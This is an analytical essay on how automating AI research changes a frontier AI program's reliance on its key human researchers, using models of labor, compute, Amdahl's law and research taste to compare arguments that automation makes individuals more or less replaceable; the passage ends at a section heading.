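# How automating AI research changes a program's dependence on its key researchers

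## What it means for an AI program to depend on particular people

An AI program is the people, models, data and computing power that one company or state devotes to developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run one. A key researcher is someone whose loss would slow the program more than the loss of an average colleague. The program's dependence on that person is how much its progress would slow, and for how long, if they left for a rival, retired or died.

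The same companies are trying to automate the work that these people do. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little or no human help. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's goal of having one by March 2028. A fully autonomous system would find a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not reached that point in any part of its AI research that it measured. People therefore still do some of the work at every company, and whether automation makes particular people matter more or less depends on which work they do.

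### One research cycle

Published accounts divide AI research into tasks differently. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their core tasks into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. For studying dependence, it helps to add a final step, authorizing what comes next, because approving a large expense requires a standing in the company that skill alone doesn't give.

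Suppose a team is trying to make its company's next language model handle long documents more cheaply. Somebody first had to choose this problem over others, such as the model's weak arithmetic. That person contributes mostly research taste, meaning skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. Six of Owen's eight participants stressed the importance of planning and creating hypotheses, although their accounts suggested that these take up little dedicated time. One pointed out that a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant, whatever happens afterwards. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, meaning that a few are worth far more than all the ordinary ones. If so, choosing experiments well is very valuable.

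Choosing a problem for a whole team also takes authority, because it commits months of other people's work. Direction-setting, which means deciding which research questions a program pursues and which experiments it runs, tends to fall to senior people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the usual progression at the company: new employees carry out tasks that someone else specified, more experienced ones are given a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

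Suppose the team settles on sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others, and a sparse version saves computing power by working out only some of those relations. Someone then has to design the experiment, which means deciding how small a model to test, what to compare it with, and which result would count as failure. Experimental taste is skill at making these decisions once the problem has been chosen. Small trials use less computing power, but they can mislead. One of the researchers who spoke to Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It may do nothing for GPT-2, yet it works on the larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. Senior researchers do not necessarily design the experiments themselves. Owen found that, roughly, advisers did the high-level planning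 and their juniors did the detailed planning.

Execution means implementing, running and debugging experiments in a line of research that someone has already chosen. All of Owen's participants described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and one expected a fairly complex training method to take five rounds of debugging. Execution is mostly skill, and AI systems have taken over much of it. More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 came from its own model, Claude. But some of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. One of Owen's participants had to reverse-engineer the hardware design of AI chips to write faster code for them. Another thought that writing the code yourself, and remembering each decision, is part of understanding a new experiment well enough to fix it later.

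To run the experiment, the team needs experiment compute, the computing power that a program uses to test research ideas rather than to run AI agents or serve customers. A small trial may need only a command to start it. A large one has to run across many machines at once, and somebody must watch it for signs of failure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe this monitoring as a matter of heuristics and interventions on the fly. Tacit knowledge probably matters more here than anywhere else in the cycle. One of Owen's participants spent much of the working day on problems with large computing clusters, and said that a typical research paper would mention none of this work. Running experiments also involves authority, because experiment compute is scarce and somebody has to allocate it. Toner and colleagues list that allocation among the tasks of research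 scientists, alongside forming hypotheses.

The trial ends, and the sparse model turns out slightly worse than the ordinary one. The idea may be bad, but there may also be a bug, or the trial model may have been too small to show the benefit. Interpreting the result takes the same experimental taste as designing the test, plus a close knowledge of how the team built it. If the team misreads the result, it either drops a good idea or spends real money scaling up a bad one. An odd result often leads to a smaller research cycle within the larger one, with its own hypothesis about the cause and its own experiment, so the same project may depend on one person's judgment dozens of times.

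Say the team finds a bug, repeats the trial and gets a good result. Someone must now decide whether to use sparse attention in the company's next flagship model, which would commit a large training run to it. Authorization is the approval of consequential steps such as a large training run or a deployment. It takes judgment, but it depends on a particular person because the company gave that person the authority to approve. Chan and colleagues want companies to track, among other measures, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and lists of the permissions that AI systems hold. Both are relevant to whether humans still control this last step.

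When a person leaves a program, it loses their skill and any tacit knowledge that colleagues don't share. The company can give their authority to someone else the same day, though colleagues may take longer to trust the new holder. How quickly a successor can match the lost skill depends on the kind of skill. People get better at designing experiments fairly fast because an experiment often gives feedback within hours or days. Learning to choose good problems takes longer because it may not be clear for months or years whether a choice was a good one.

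### What a program can copy

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights, which are enough to run it on adequate hardware. Because the weights can be copied, a company that trains one good automated researcher can run as many identical instances of it as its computing power allows. Chan and colleagues add that these instances could work in parallel around the clock, and much faster than people. A company cannot copy a human researcher, so if that person leaves, the program loses the only instance it had.

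However, a copy has only what the original learned in training. Two of Owen's participants doubted that the undocumented part of their work appears in training data at all. If they are right, an automated researcher and its copies would all lack it. Copying researchers also doesn't add compute for experiments.

In March 2024, Forethought tried to quantify that last limit by interviewing five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee of their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, providing 900 times as much mental labor. They were to assume that there was enough compute to run the copies and that compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the time that experiments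 take to run as the main constraint. These guesses are weak evidence, because they come from only five people, who called them highly uncertain. They do give a range for the acceleration that full automation might bring, and a fivefold speedup, which is within that range, will serve as an example.

### Three measures of dependence

There are several ways to measure how much losing a researcher would hurt a program. One is the percentage slowdown, which is how far the program's rate of progress falls below what it would have been had she stayed. Another is the replacement time, which is how long the program takes to return to its former pace, whether by finding a successor, spreading her work among colleagues or giving it to AI systems. A third is the progress forgone, which is what the program would have achieved in that time but did not.

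Progress needs a unit, and a convenient one is the amount that the program used to make in a month before automation. Call this a month at the old pace. If the slowdown is constant until the replacement is complete, then

progress forgone = slowdown × replacement time × speed,

where speed is the number of old-pace months that the program normally covers in one calendar month.

Before automation, the program's speed is 1, so if a departure slows it by 20% for six months, it loses 0.20 × 6 × 1 = 1.2 months of progress. If automation makes the program five times faster and the same departure still slows it by 20% for six months, it makes 24 months of progress at the old pace instead of 30. It therefore loses six months of progress, five times as much as before. But at full speed it can make up those six months in 1.2 calendar months, so it is no further behind its own schedule than the slower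 program was.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A manager who wants to know how late the next model will be should use the 1.2 calendar months. Someone comparing the program with a rival that also moves five times faster but lost nobody should also consider the six months, because that is how much more research the rival has done, measured at the old pace. The two figures can also diverge over time. If the program keeps accelerating and its speed depends only on how far its own research has got, the delay stays at 1.2 calendar months while the gap in progress widens, reaching 12 old-pace months when the program moves at ten times the old pace. If the acceleration instead comes from outside, such as from new chips that arrive on a fixed date, the gap stays at six old-pace months, which the program could cover in 0.6 calendar months at tenfold speed.

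The example keeps the slowdown and the replacement time fixed to isolate the effect of speed, but automation would very likely change them too. If AI systems could absorb the departed person's work within one month, the fast program would lose 0.20 × 1 × 5 = 1 month of progress at the old pace, slightly less than the slow program lost. If instead so much work depended on that one person's decisions that the departure slowed the program by 60% for six months, it would lose 18 months of progress at the old pace and fall 3.6 calendar months behind. Real recovery is also more gradual than the formula assumes, and a slowdown that shrinks evenly to zero over the six months loses half as much progress. These percentages are hypothetical, but a faster program can depend on a person more or less than a slow one does, according to how automation changes the slowdown and the replacement time.

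### Which step stays human

People who expect dependence to shrink do so because automated researchers can be copied. Once an automated researcher can do what a leading human researcher does, a program can run thousands of instances of it, and none of them will resign. Losing any one person then does the program little harm. It depends instead on its model weights and the computing power to run them.

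Those who expect dependence to grow argue that when AI systems can implement almost any experiment with little human time, a program will have far more experiments to choose from than it has the compute to run. Progress would then depend on the few senior people who choose well. Each of them would direct much more work than before, so losing one would do more harm to the program.

Both sides can accept that AI systems are taking over execution. They disagree about which step of the research cycle stays human, and for how long. Toner and colleagues report a more general form of this disagreement from an expert workshop in July 2025, and describe several ways automation might go. In one, AI systems take over a growing share of the work until people have almost no part in it, and capabilities either explode or level off early. Another rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that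 speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once some other part sets the pace. AI systems might write the code and run the experiments, but people would still have to devise whole new research programs, and this would hold everything else to human speed. In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI systems cannot yet make. Some step would then always need people, but that step would keep changing, and the people a program depends on most might change with it.

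How long a program depends on particular people matters as much as which people it depends on. Anthropic counts research taste as a human advantage only "for now", and suggests that it may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. If so, a program could depend more on its best judges of research for a few years, while AI systems can easily execute research but still lack taste, and much less afterwards.

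## The argument that copied AI researchers make individuals replaceable

Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* sets out the argument from copying at length. In the essay, Google runs a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the company's most celebrated engineers, with their skills, judgment and tacit knowledge intact. The essay puts the chance that companies will work roughly this way at only 25%. Similarly, in Cold Takes' *the duplicator*, copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna pursue all the experiments that the original has no time for.

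Copied AI researchers make individuals replaceable only if four conditions hold. The AI systems must match the key researcher on the tasks that made her hard to replace. The program must be able to copy that skill for no more than the cost of running it. The knowledge the program relies on must be in its records and models rather than in people's heads. And no decision can require waiting for one particular person. If any of these conditions fails, the program still depends on somebody, though perhaps on fewer people than before.

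### Matching the person who leaves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at an equal cost. Matching a key researcher is a higher standard than matching researchers in general. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that there might be only "double digits" of people behind the biggest innovations in AI. If he is right, a system as good as a typical employee could replace most of a company's research staff without replacing the people the company most fears losing.

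Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite AI systems that have already found better solutions than human experts to a problem in safety research, and others that in some situations were better at predicting which research ideas would work. But they also point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, so even carrying out research sometimes still needs people. Researchers have not yet delegated the choice of what to work on, according to *rTaste* (2026), one of several recent attempts to measure research taste in AI systems.

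Meta reportedly planned a reorganization around AI that would have laid off thousands of people, then dropped it because the AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, 2026). A cut that large would have affected mostly ordinary staff, who should be easier to replace than a leading researcher.

### What a copy costs

Copying is the least doubtful part of the argument. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's essay, once a company has one AI system as talented as Jeff Dean, another copy would cost "pennies". The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands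 of researchers.

Some roles would still be expensive to fill. The same essay suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for one AI chief executive, because more thinking about a very valuable decision continues to be worth the cost. Directing research may be closer to that job than to an engineer's. A program might then use cheap copies to write its code but be able to afford only a few of the systems that choose its projects. It would depend heavily on its computing power, but not on any person.

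### A worked example with labor and compute

Suppose that a program's research output is the square root of its labor times its compute:

output = √(labor × compute)

Doubling both inputs doubles output, while doubling just one raises it by about 41%. If 10 of the program's 100 equally good researchers leave, labor falls to 90% of its old level and output falls to √0.9, or 0.949, of its old level, a loss of about 5%. Losing one star who did the work of ten ordinary colleagues would reduce output by the same amount.

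Now suppose the program adds AI agents that do as much work as 900 researchers, bringing its labor to the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If the same 10 people leave, labor falls by 1%, and output falls to √0.99 of its previous level, a loss of about 0.5%. The absolute loss is also smaller than before, even though the program now produces √10, or about 3.2, times as much. It equals about 1.6% of the program's original output, compared with 5% without the agents.

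Compute becomes more important. Before automation, halving compute cuts output to √0.5 of its previous level, a loss of about 29%. After automation, the agents run on compute as well, so halving it leaves the program with half its experiments and 450 researchers' worth of agents. Labor drops from 1,000 to 550, and output falls to √(0.55 × 0.5), or 0.524, of its previous level, a loss of about 48%.

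The square root is only a convenient choice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which is how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Its two models gave opposite answers, and the square root lies between them. In the simpler model, labor and compute were substitutes. In the other, which took account of the size of the leading AI models, they were complements, so a program with too little compute would gain much less from extra labor.

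For the automated program, though, the disagreement barely changes the result. As long as doubling both inputs doubles output, losing 1% of labor can't reduce output by more than 1%. Halving compute must reduce output by between 45% and 50%, because it cuts labor by 45% and experiments by 50%. A real program could reduce that loss somewhat by moving compute between agents and experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as separate bottlenecks.

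A much more important assumption is that agents substitute perfectly for people. In the example, the 10 people who leave have no skill that the agents lack, which is what the other side disputes. If instead only the 100 people could choose experiments, and agents were useless without those choices, losing 10 people would cut useful labor by 10%, however many agents the program ran. Output would then fall by 5%, as it did before automation.

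*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a less extreme model, in which research tasks complement one another and only people can do some of them. In this model, better technology can produce more research per unit of compute, and it can separately shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper copies have the first effect, but they don't make AI systems capable of new tasks, so a program that only buys more copies will still need people for the tasks AI can't do.

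### Why researchers expected experiment compute to be the limit

The five researchers Forethought interviewed had to assume that copies of an employee could perfectly substitute for the original. Their hypothetical company had 30 fast-thinking copies of every employee, so a resignation would have barely harmed it. The researchers' individual estimates varied widely.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Overall pace of AI progress | Speedup of experiments from better design |
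|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 years | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | Some, but less than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 years | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 years | 10% to 15% |

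With 900 times the labor and no extra compute for experiments, the square-root formula implies that a program would progress 30 times as fast. None of the five estimated an overall pace more than 20 times as fast, and most estimates were far lower. They evidently expected a shortage of compute to limit the gains from extra labor more than the formula does.

One researcher said that AI companies already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labor wouldn't speed up research enormously. Another listed many places to look for improvements, including the choice of training data and small changes to a model's architecture, but each would need compute to test. Small experiments are sometimes misleading, but compute limits them less, because most of the work is writing the code, which the copies could do very quickly. One researcher also worried that the copies would make work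 for each other, such as reviewing each other's code.

They disagreed about how much more a program could learn from the same compute by thinking harder. One doubted that near-perfect choices of experiments would be much better than those competent researchers already make, partly because results are noisy. Others expected better design to make experiments several times faster. If competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could, nobody's judgment is very hard to replace, with or without AI. But if the best choices are several times better, a program short of compute has good reason to keep whoever makes them until an AI system can do the same.

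Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and considered them most representative of researchers who expect rapid progress. One interviewee objected to the scenario, saying that real AI systems would be much better than people at some things and worse at others.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one AI system have more or less the same prejudices, unlike a group of human researchers, so adding copies may not add many new ideas or catch many mistakes.

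Even separately built models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

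A legal test gives some idea of how much accuracy a group of models can lose when its members make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The test was multiple-choice, unlike research, and it used different models rather than copies. Copies share all their weights, so they probably have more errors in common than different models do.

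Experiments will catch some of these errors. If every copy wrongly expects an idea to work, a test can prove them all wrong. But an idea that no copy proposes is never tested, so a shared blind spot about what to try is more serious than a shared mistake about how a trial will turn out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that when many researchers rely on the same models, their ideas may be no better individually while the pool becomes less varied. Scoring the ideas one at a time would not reveal this loss of variety.

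The copies could be made less alike by giving them different instructions or by using several models, and this partly works. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared four ways of getting AI agents to propose research. The variety of the literature they cited differed about threefold between methods, but how well their proposals matched the research that people actually did hardly changed. It seems easier to make agents' ideas more varied than to steer them toward ideas that human researchers find worthwhile. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), which studied agents carrying out empirical research from start to finish, is more encouraging. It describes the agents as diverse in their methods and consistent in their findings.

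If the blind spots persist, a program would benefit from keeping some people who think differently from its models, but that doesn't make any particular one of them indispensable. A researcher whose unusual ideas keep turning out right would be harder to replace, because the program would need her judgment and not just a different way of thinking.

### Know-how in records or in heads

Copies of an AI researcher lack any tacit knowledge that was missing from its training, such as a leading human researcher's memory of why the team abandoned an approach two years ago.

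Published research contains very little of this history. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tried to recover it from the public code behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers usually save successive versions of their code, which show how a project changed. Gong and colleagues started with about 15,000 papers and found usable histories for 599, or roughly 4%. Those projects involved 13,271 research decisions. Their researchers later abandoned or replaced almost a quarter of these, and finished papers rarely mention such dead ends.

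When Gong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol lessons distilled from the histories, it suggested more informative next steps for a project. At least some research judgment therefore leaves traces that a model can learn from. An AI company has far more of these traces than the public does, because it can keep every version of its code and the results of every failed run. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that AI companies have "unmatched data" on their own workflows, and give this as one reason AI research may be automated early.

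Still, a change in the code shows what a researcher did but often not why. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) is relatively optimistic about filling the gaps. It sorts the tacit knowledge missing from a paper into choices recoverable from the code of related papers, choices that become clear only when someone runs the code, and conventions inferable from how a whole research community writes its code. But this definition covers only what somebody can eventually recover from such sources, so it excludes anything that exists solely in conversation.

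Collins and Thorne think that much of the important knowledge is in conversation. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), they argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed by talking in small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. They attribute much of the apparent progress of language models to people writing down what they used to say. If they are right, a company could capture more of this knowledge by transcribing its researchers' discussions, though people may talk less freely when they know they are being recorded.

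This suggests a stronger reply to the objection about tacit knowledge. A program needn't wait for its researchers to document what they know if it can train models on their work as they do it. *Four views of AI automation* describes two stages. First, companies record what researchers do and train models to imitate it. Then reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results, teaches the models to do things that people never did. Davidson similarly told Transformer that AI companies produce the data they need, because their own employees are constantly demonstrating how to do AI research.

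Meta has tried something like the first stage on ordinary office work. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers to train AI agents in skills such as using dropdown menus. The software captured keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and occasionally took screenshots, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the scheme, and some feared it would help build their replacements, as Mathur wrote in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the scheme after an engineer found that the recordings, including private conversations, were accessible across the company. It hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

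OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly asked outside contractors to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other real work from previous jobs, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*.

Neither case is good evidence that a company can capture a leading researcher's judgment. Knowing how someone uses a menu does little to explain why she picked one experiment over another, and a spreadsheet seldom includes the alternatives its author rejected. Recording also has to start well before the researcher leaves, and she has little reason to cooperate if she thinks it will make her replaceable.

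Records of experiments may be more useful than records of people. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies whether models can predict the results of new experiments from past ones, so that unnecessary runs can be avoided. It warns that this could concentrate advantages among organizations with large archives. A program with thorough records can keep learning from an experiment after the person who designed it has left.

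### Decisions that wait for one person

A program with excellent records and thousands of capable agents can still halt if only one person is allowed to approve decisions. In Dwarkesh Podcast's essay, this problem disappears because copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle all negotiations. That would require the company to give the copies authority as well as work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs even if research could be automated.

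Some safety proposals would deliberately keep such a delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring independent evaluation of AI systems before companies deploy them internally, and wider consultation before development continues. Rules like these could delay research until it is approved, but the approval would depend on an office that different people can hold.

Delays can also come from habit. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that executives in human companies sometimes hold up information, and thought that a company made up mostly of AI workers might become much more efficient by solving such problems. But the researcher also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies already run despite these problems. If so, a program will benefit less from adding people or agents who can approve experiments than from finding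 someone who recognizes the exceptional ones.

A research lead who insists on reading every proposal can hold up a thousand agents as easily as a hundred people. If she leaves, a deputy can take over her authority at once, but the program loses any advantage her judgment had over the deputy's. When a thousand agents act on each choice, even a slightly worse choice can waste a lot of compute.

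## The argument that a few people's judgment becomes the limit on progress

A thousand agents waiting for one person's decision are an extreme case of Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 100-hour research cycle, one person might spend 10 hours setting direction, and her team might then spend 90 hours on execution. If AI systems make execution ten times faster, it takes 9 hours and the cycle takes 19, so the program moves about 5.3 times as fast. Even instant execution couldn't make the program more than ten times as fast, because setting direction would still take 10 hours.

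Suppose the person who sets direction leaves, and her successor takes twice as long to do the same job. The cycle grows from 100 hours to 110 (10% longer) before automation, and from 19 hours to 29 (about 53% longer) with automated execution. The table shows the effect of the same departure at two further stages. It excludes the time AI systems need to set direction.

| Stage | Human direction-setting | Execution | Full cycle | Cycle after the departure | Increase |
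|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 hours | 90 hours | 100 hours | 110 hours | 10% |
| AI does most of the execution | 10 hours | 9 hours | 19 hours | 29 hours | 53% |
| AI also does most of the direction-setting | 1 hour | 9 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours | 10% |
| AI does all of the direction-setting | None | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours | 0% |

When each cycle takes 53% longer, the rate of progress falls by about 34%. If it takes six months to find someone as fast as she was, the program falls about two calendar months behind, compared with about half a month before automation. Measured in months of work at the pre-automation pace, it loses nearly 11 months instead of about half a month. The program's dependence on her had grown by every measure, although she was no better at her job than before.

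She would probably plan the next project while the team worked on the current one, though. Before automation, she needs only 10 hours to prepare work that will keep the team busy for 90. A successor who needs 20 hours never keeps them waiting, so her departure wouldn't slow the program. With automated execution, the agents finish in 9 hours and wait for her, so a successor who takes twice as long halves the program's output. Automation therefore increases the program's dependence on her much more when planning and execution overlap. This case may be closer to Anthropic's expectation that people will spend most of their time on direction-setting, a single-digit percentage of the work, and that each person will steer far more than before.

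Waiting for experiments to run has the opposite effect. If 40 of the 90 hours of execution are computing time that AI systems can't shorten, making the other 50 hours ten times faster leaves a full cycle of 55 hours. The departure lengthens it by 18%, to 65 hours. A shortage of compute makes slow decisions less harmful but bad ones more harmful, because the program has fewer chances to try something else.

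Other human steps could also limit progress. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. But a company can spread code review over many employees, so it would depend more on having enough reviewers than on any one of them.

### Slow decisions and bad decisions

Amdahl's law is only about time, so by that measure a researcher who quickly picks a useless experiment looks better than one who slowly picks a good one. The law was at issue in a dispute over AI 2027, a forecast that AI systems would make AI research 25 times faster once they could do the best human researcher's job. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that very large speedups are possible only if AI can accelerate almost every part of the work, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and informally trying out new models.

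The forecast had already addressed this objection, using a hypothetical AI system that was very good at selecting experiments but bad at implementing them. If implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster, speeding up everything else could at most double the pace of research. But if the system chose much better experiments, progress could still more than double, because progress depends on the value of each experiment and on how many the program runs.

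The essay replies that research involves too many different activities for progress to be a simple product, and that AI systems will probably learn to choose experiments well after they learn to implement them. Its author later conceded that the objection relied mainly on a misunderstanding of how capable the forecast's AI systems were supposed to be. The concession doesn't affect the point about which skill comes first, and that point matters more for a program's dependence on its key researchers. If AI systems learn to implement experiments first, people will for a time choose the experiments that the systems run.

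Choosing well could also become more valuable during that period. Imagine a program with 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and enough compute to test 50. Choosing at random would find five good ideas on average, while a perfect judge would find all 10, twice as many. If AI agents then produce 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and the program can still test only 50, random choice would still find five on average, but the perfect judge would find 50, ten times as many. She would have to read 1,000 proposals, though, and if she could read only 100, she would find about 10 good ones. To do better, she would need AI systems to discard most of the proposals before she saw them, and those systems would then be doing some of the judging.

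Automation may also make the key researcher better at her remaining work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which a worker has a fixed amount of time and the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole result. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

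To see how large this effect could be, suppose a research lead divides a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the square root of the time she spends on it, and the overall value of the work is the product of the ten qualities. If AI systems take over eight tasks and do them as well as she did, she can spend 20 hours instead of 4 on each of the other two. The quality of each rises by a factor of √5, so the overall value rises fivefold. But if the AI systems do each of the eight tasks only 90% as well as she did, the overall value only about doubles, because the eight small losses also multiply.

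Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because it increases the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain. By the same reasoning, losing a research lead could do more harm to a program because AI systems had taken over most of her job. The result applies only to partial automation, so it doesn't imply that she would remain as valuable once AI systems could also do the remaining tasks.

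### A laboratory with one leader

Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team* (2026), gives a simple formula for the relationship between judgment and execution. A laboratory has one leader with judgment C, who divides her attention among its projects. Its output is

output = C^(1−β) × X^β

where X is the total amount of execution and β is a number between 0 and 1. With Fourie's benchmark of β = 0.6, 1% more execution gives about 0.6% more output. Each unit of execution costs c, and the laboratory buys whatever amount gives it the largest surplus of output over cost. That amount is X = C × (β/c)^(1/(1−β)), so

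output = C × (β/c)^(β/(1−β))

When β is 0.6, the last exponent is 1.5, so cutting the cost of execution to a tenth multiplies the output from each unit of judgment by 10^1.5, or about 32. Full automation would cut the cost by this much in Fourie's benchmark case, where an AI system costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task.

If the leader leaves and her successor has half as much judgment, it will be worth buying only half as much execution, and the laboratory's output will halve. This is true whether execution is expensive or cheap. Because automation makes output 32 times as large, it also makes the absolute loss 32 times as large, but the percentage loss is still 50%.

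An AI program couldn't easily follow this path. To get 32 times the output, the laboratory has to buy 316 times as much execution, which means spending 32 times as much on it even after its cost falls tenfold. With a fixed budget, the laboratory can buy only ten times as much execution, which raises output about fourfold. Halving the leader's judgment then reduces output by 24% both before and after automation, because the weaker leader still runs the same amount of execution.

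The figure of 32 also depends heavily on β. Fourie's forecasts allow values from 0.4 to 0.8, and across that range the same fall in cost multiplies output by about 5 to 10,000, so 32 can't serve as an estimate for a real company. The more robust result is that the percentage loss stays constant while the absolute loss grows.

Fourie mainly studied the size of research teams. Cheaper execution lets a laboratory take on more work, so at first it hires more people even as AI systems do a growing share of each project. At the benchmark values, if no task inherently requires a human, the laboratory keeps hiring until AI does about 93% of the execution and the staff is about 6.5 times its original size. It then shrinks until only the leader is left.

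Such a laboratory could lose any of its former staff without harm, but it would have no one to replace its leader. Fourie points out that if people learn judgment by doing research, automating that work could leave the next generation with less judgment. An AI program would then take longer to replace a key researcher. A company might avoid the problem by paying junior researchers to run experiments as training, even though agents could run them more cheaply.

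*AI and the Research Team* is an unreviewed working paper about academic teams, and its model treats judgment as a fixed input that AI can never supply. Fourie also examined 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers and detected no change in team size through 2025 that could be linked to AI. Fourie attributes this to how few researchers had adopted AI agents by then. The number of authors on a preprint is also a poor measure of how much the leader's judgment contributed.

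### How easily execution makes up for judgment

In the Amdahl example, losing the same person causes a larger percentage slowdown after automation than before, whereas in Fourie's model the percentage doesn't change. The results differ because the two assume different elasticities of substitution between judgment and execution.

In Fourie's formula the elasticity is 1, so extra execution can always make up for weaker judgment. When β is 0.6, a laboratory whose new leader has half the judgment of the old one can restore its output with about 59% more execution. In the Amdahl example, the elasticity is 0.5 if judgment and execution stand for the speeds of the two steps, and faster execution can't always make up for slower judgment. Before automation, the team could make up for the slower successor by finishing its work in 80 hours instead of 90. After automation, the successor's 20 hours of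 direction-setting are longer than the old leader's whole 19-hour cycle, so even instant execution wouldn't restore the old pace.

A general formula covers both cases:

output = (0.1 × C^r + 0.9 × X^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), and the formula approaches C^0.1 × X^0.9 as r approaches 0. The weights match the 10 and 90 hours in the example. The next table shows what happens if judgment halves and the program keeps execution the same. Execution is 1 before automation and 10 after it.

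| Elasticity | Percentage loss before automation | Percentage loss after automation | Absolute loss after automation, relative to original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in the Amdahl example | 9% | 34% | 181% |
| 1, as in Fourie's formula | 7% | 7% | 53% |
| 2 | 6% | 2% | 17% |
| Infinite | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |

Infinite elasticity means that agents can do anything the departed researcher did, as in the earlier example with 900 agents. The absolute loss then stays the same. At any lower elasticity the absolute loss grows, but the percentage loss grows only if the elasticity is below 1.

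Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether a few people's judgment will limit progress, because they concern labor and compute, and judgment is only one part of labor. The elasticity may also vary from one AI system to another. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that cognitive tools replace skill in implementation, but leaves open whether a given tool makes judgment more valuable. A coding agent that tests whatever a researcher suggests probably makes her judgment more valuable, while a system that ranks her suggestions and proposes better ones might make it less necessary.

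### How the AI Futures Model adds up research taste

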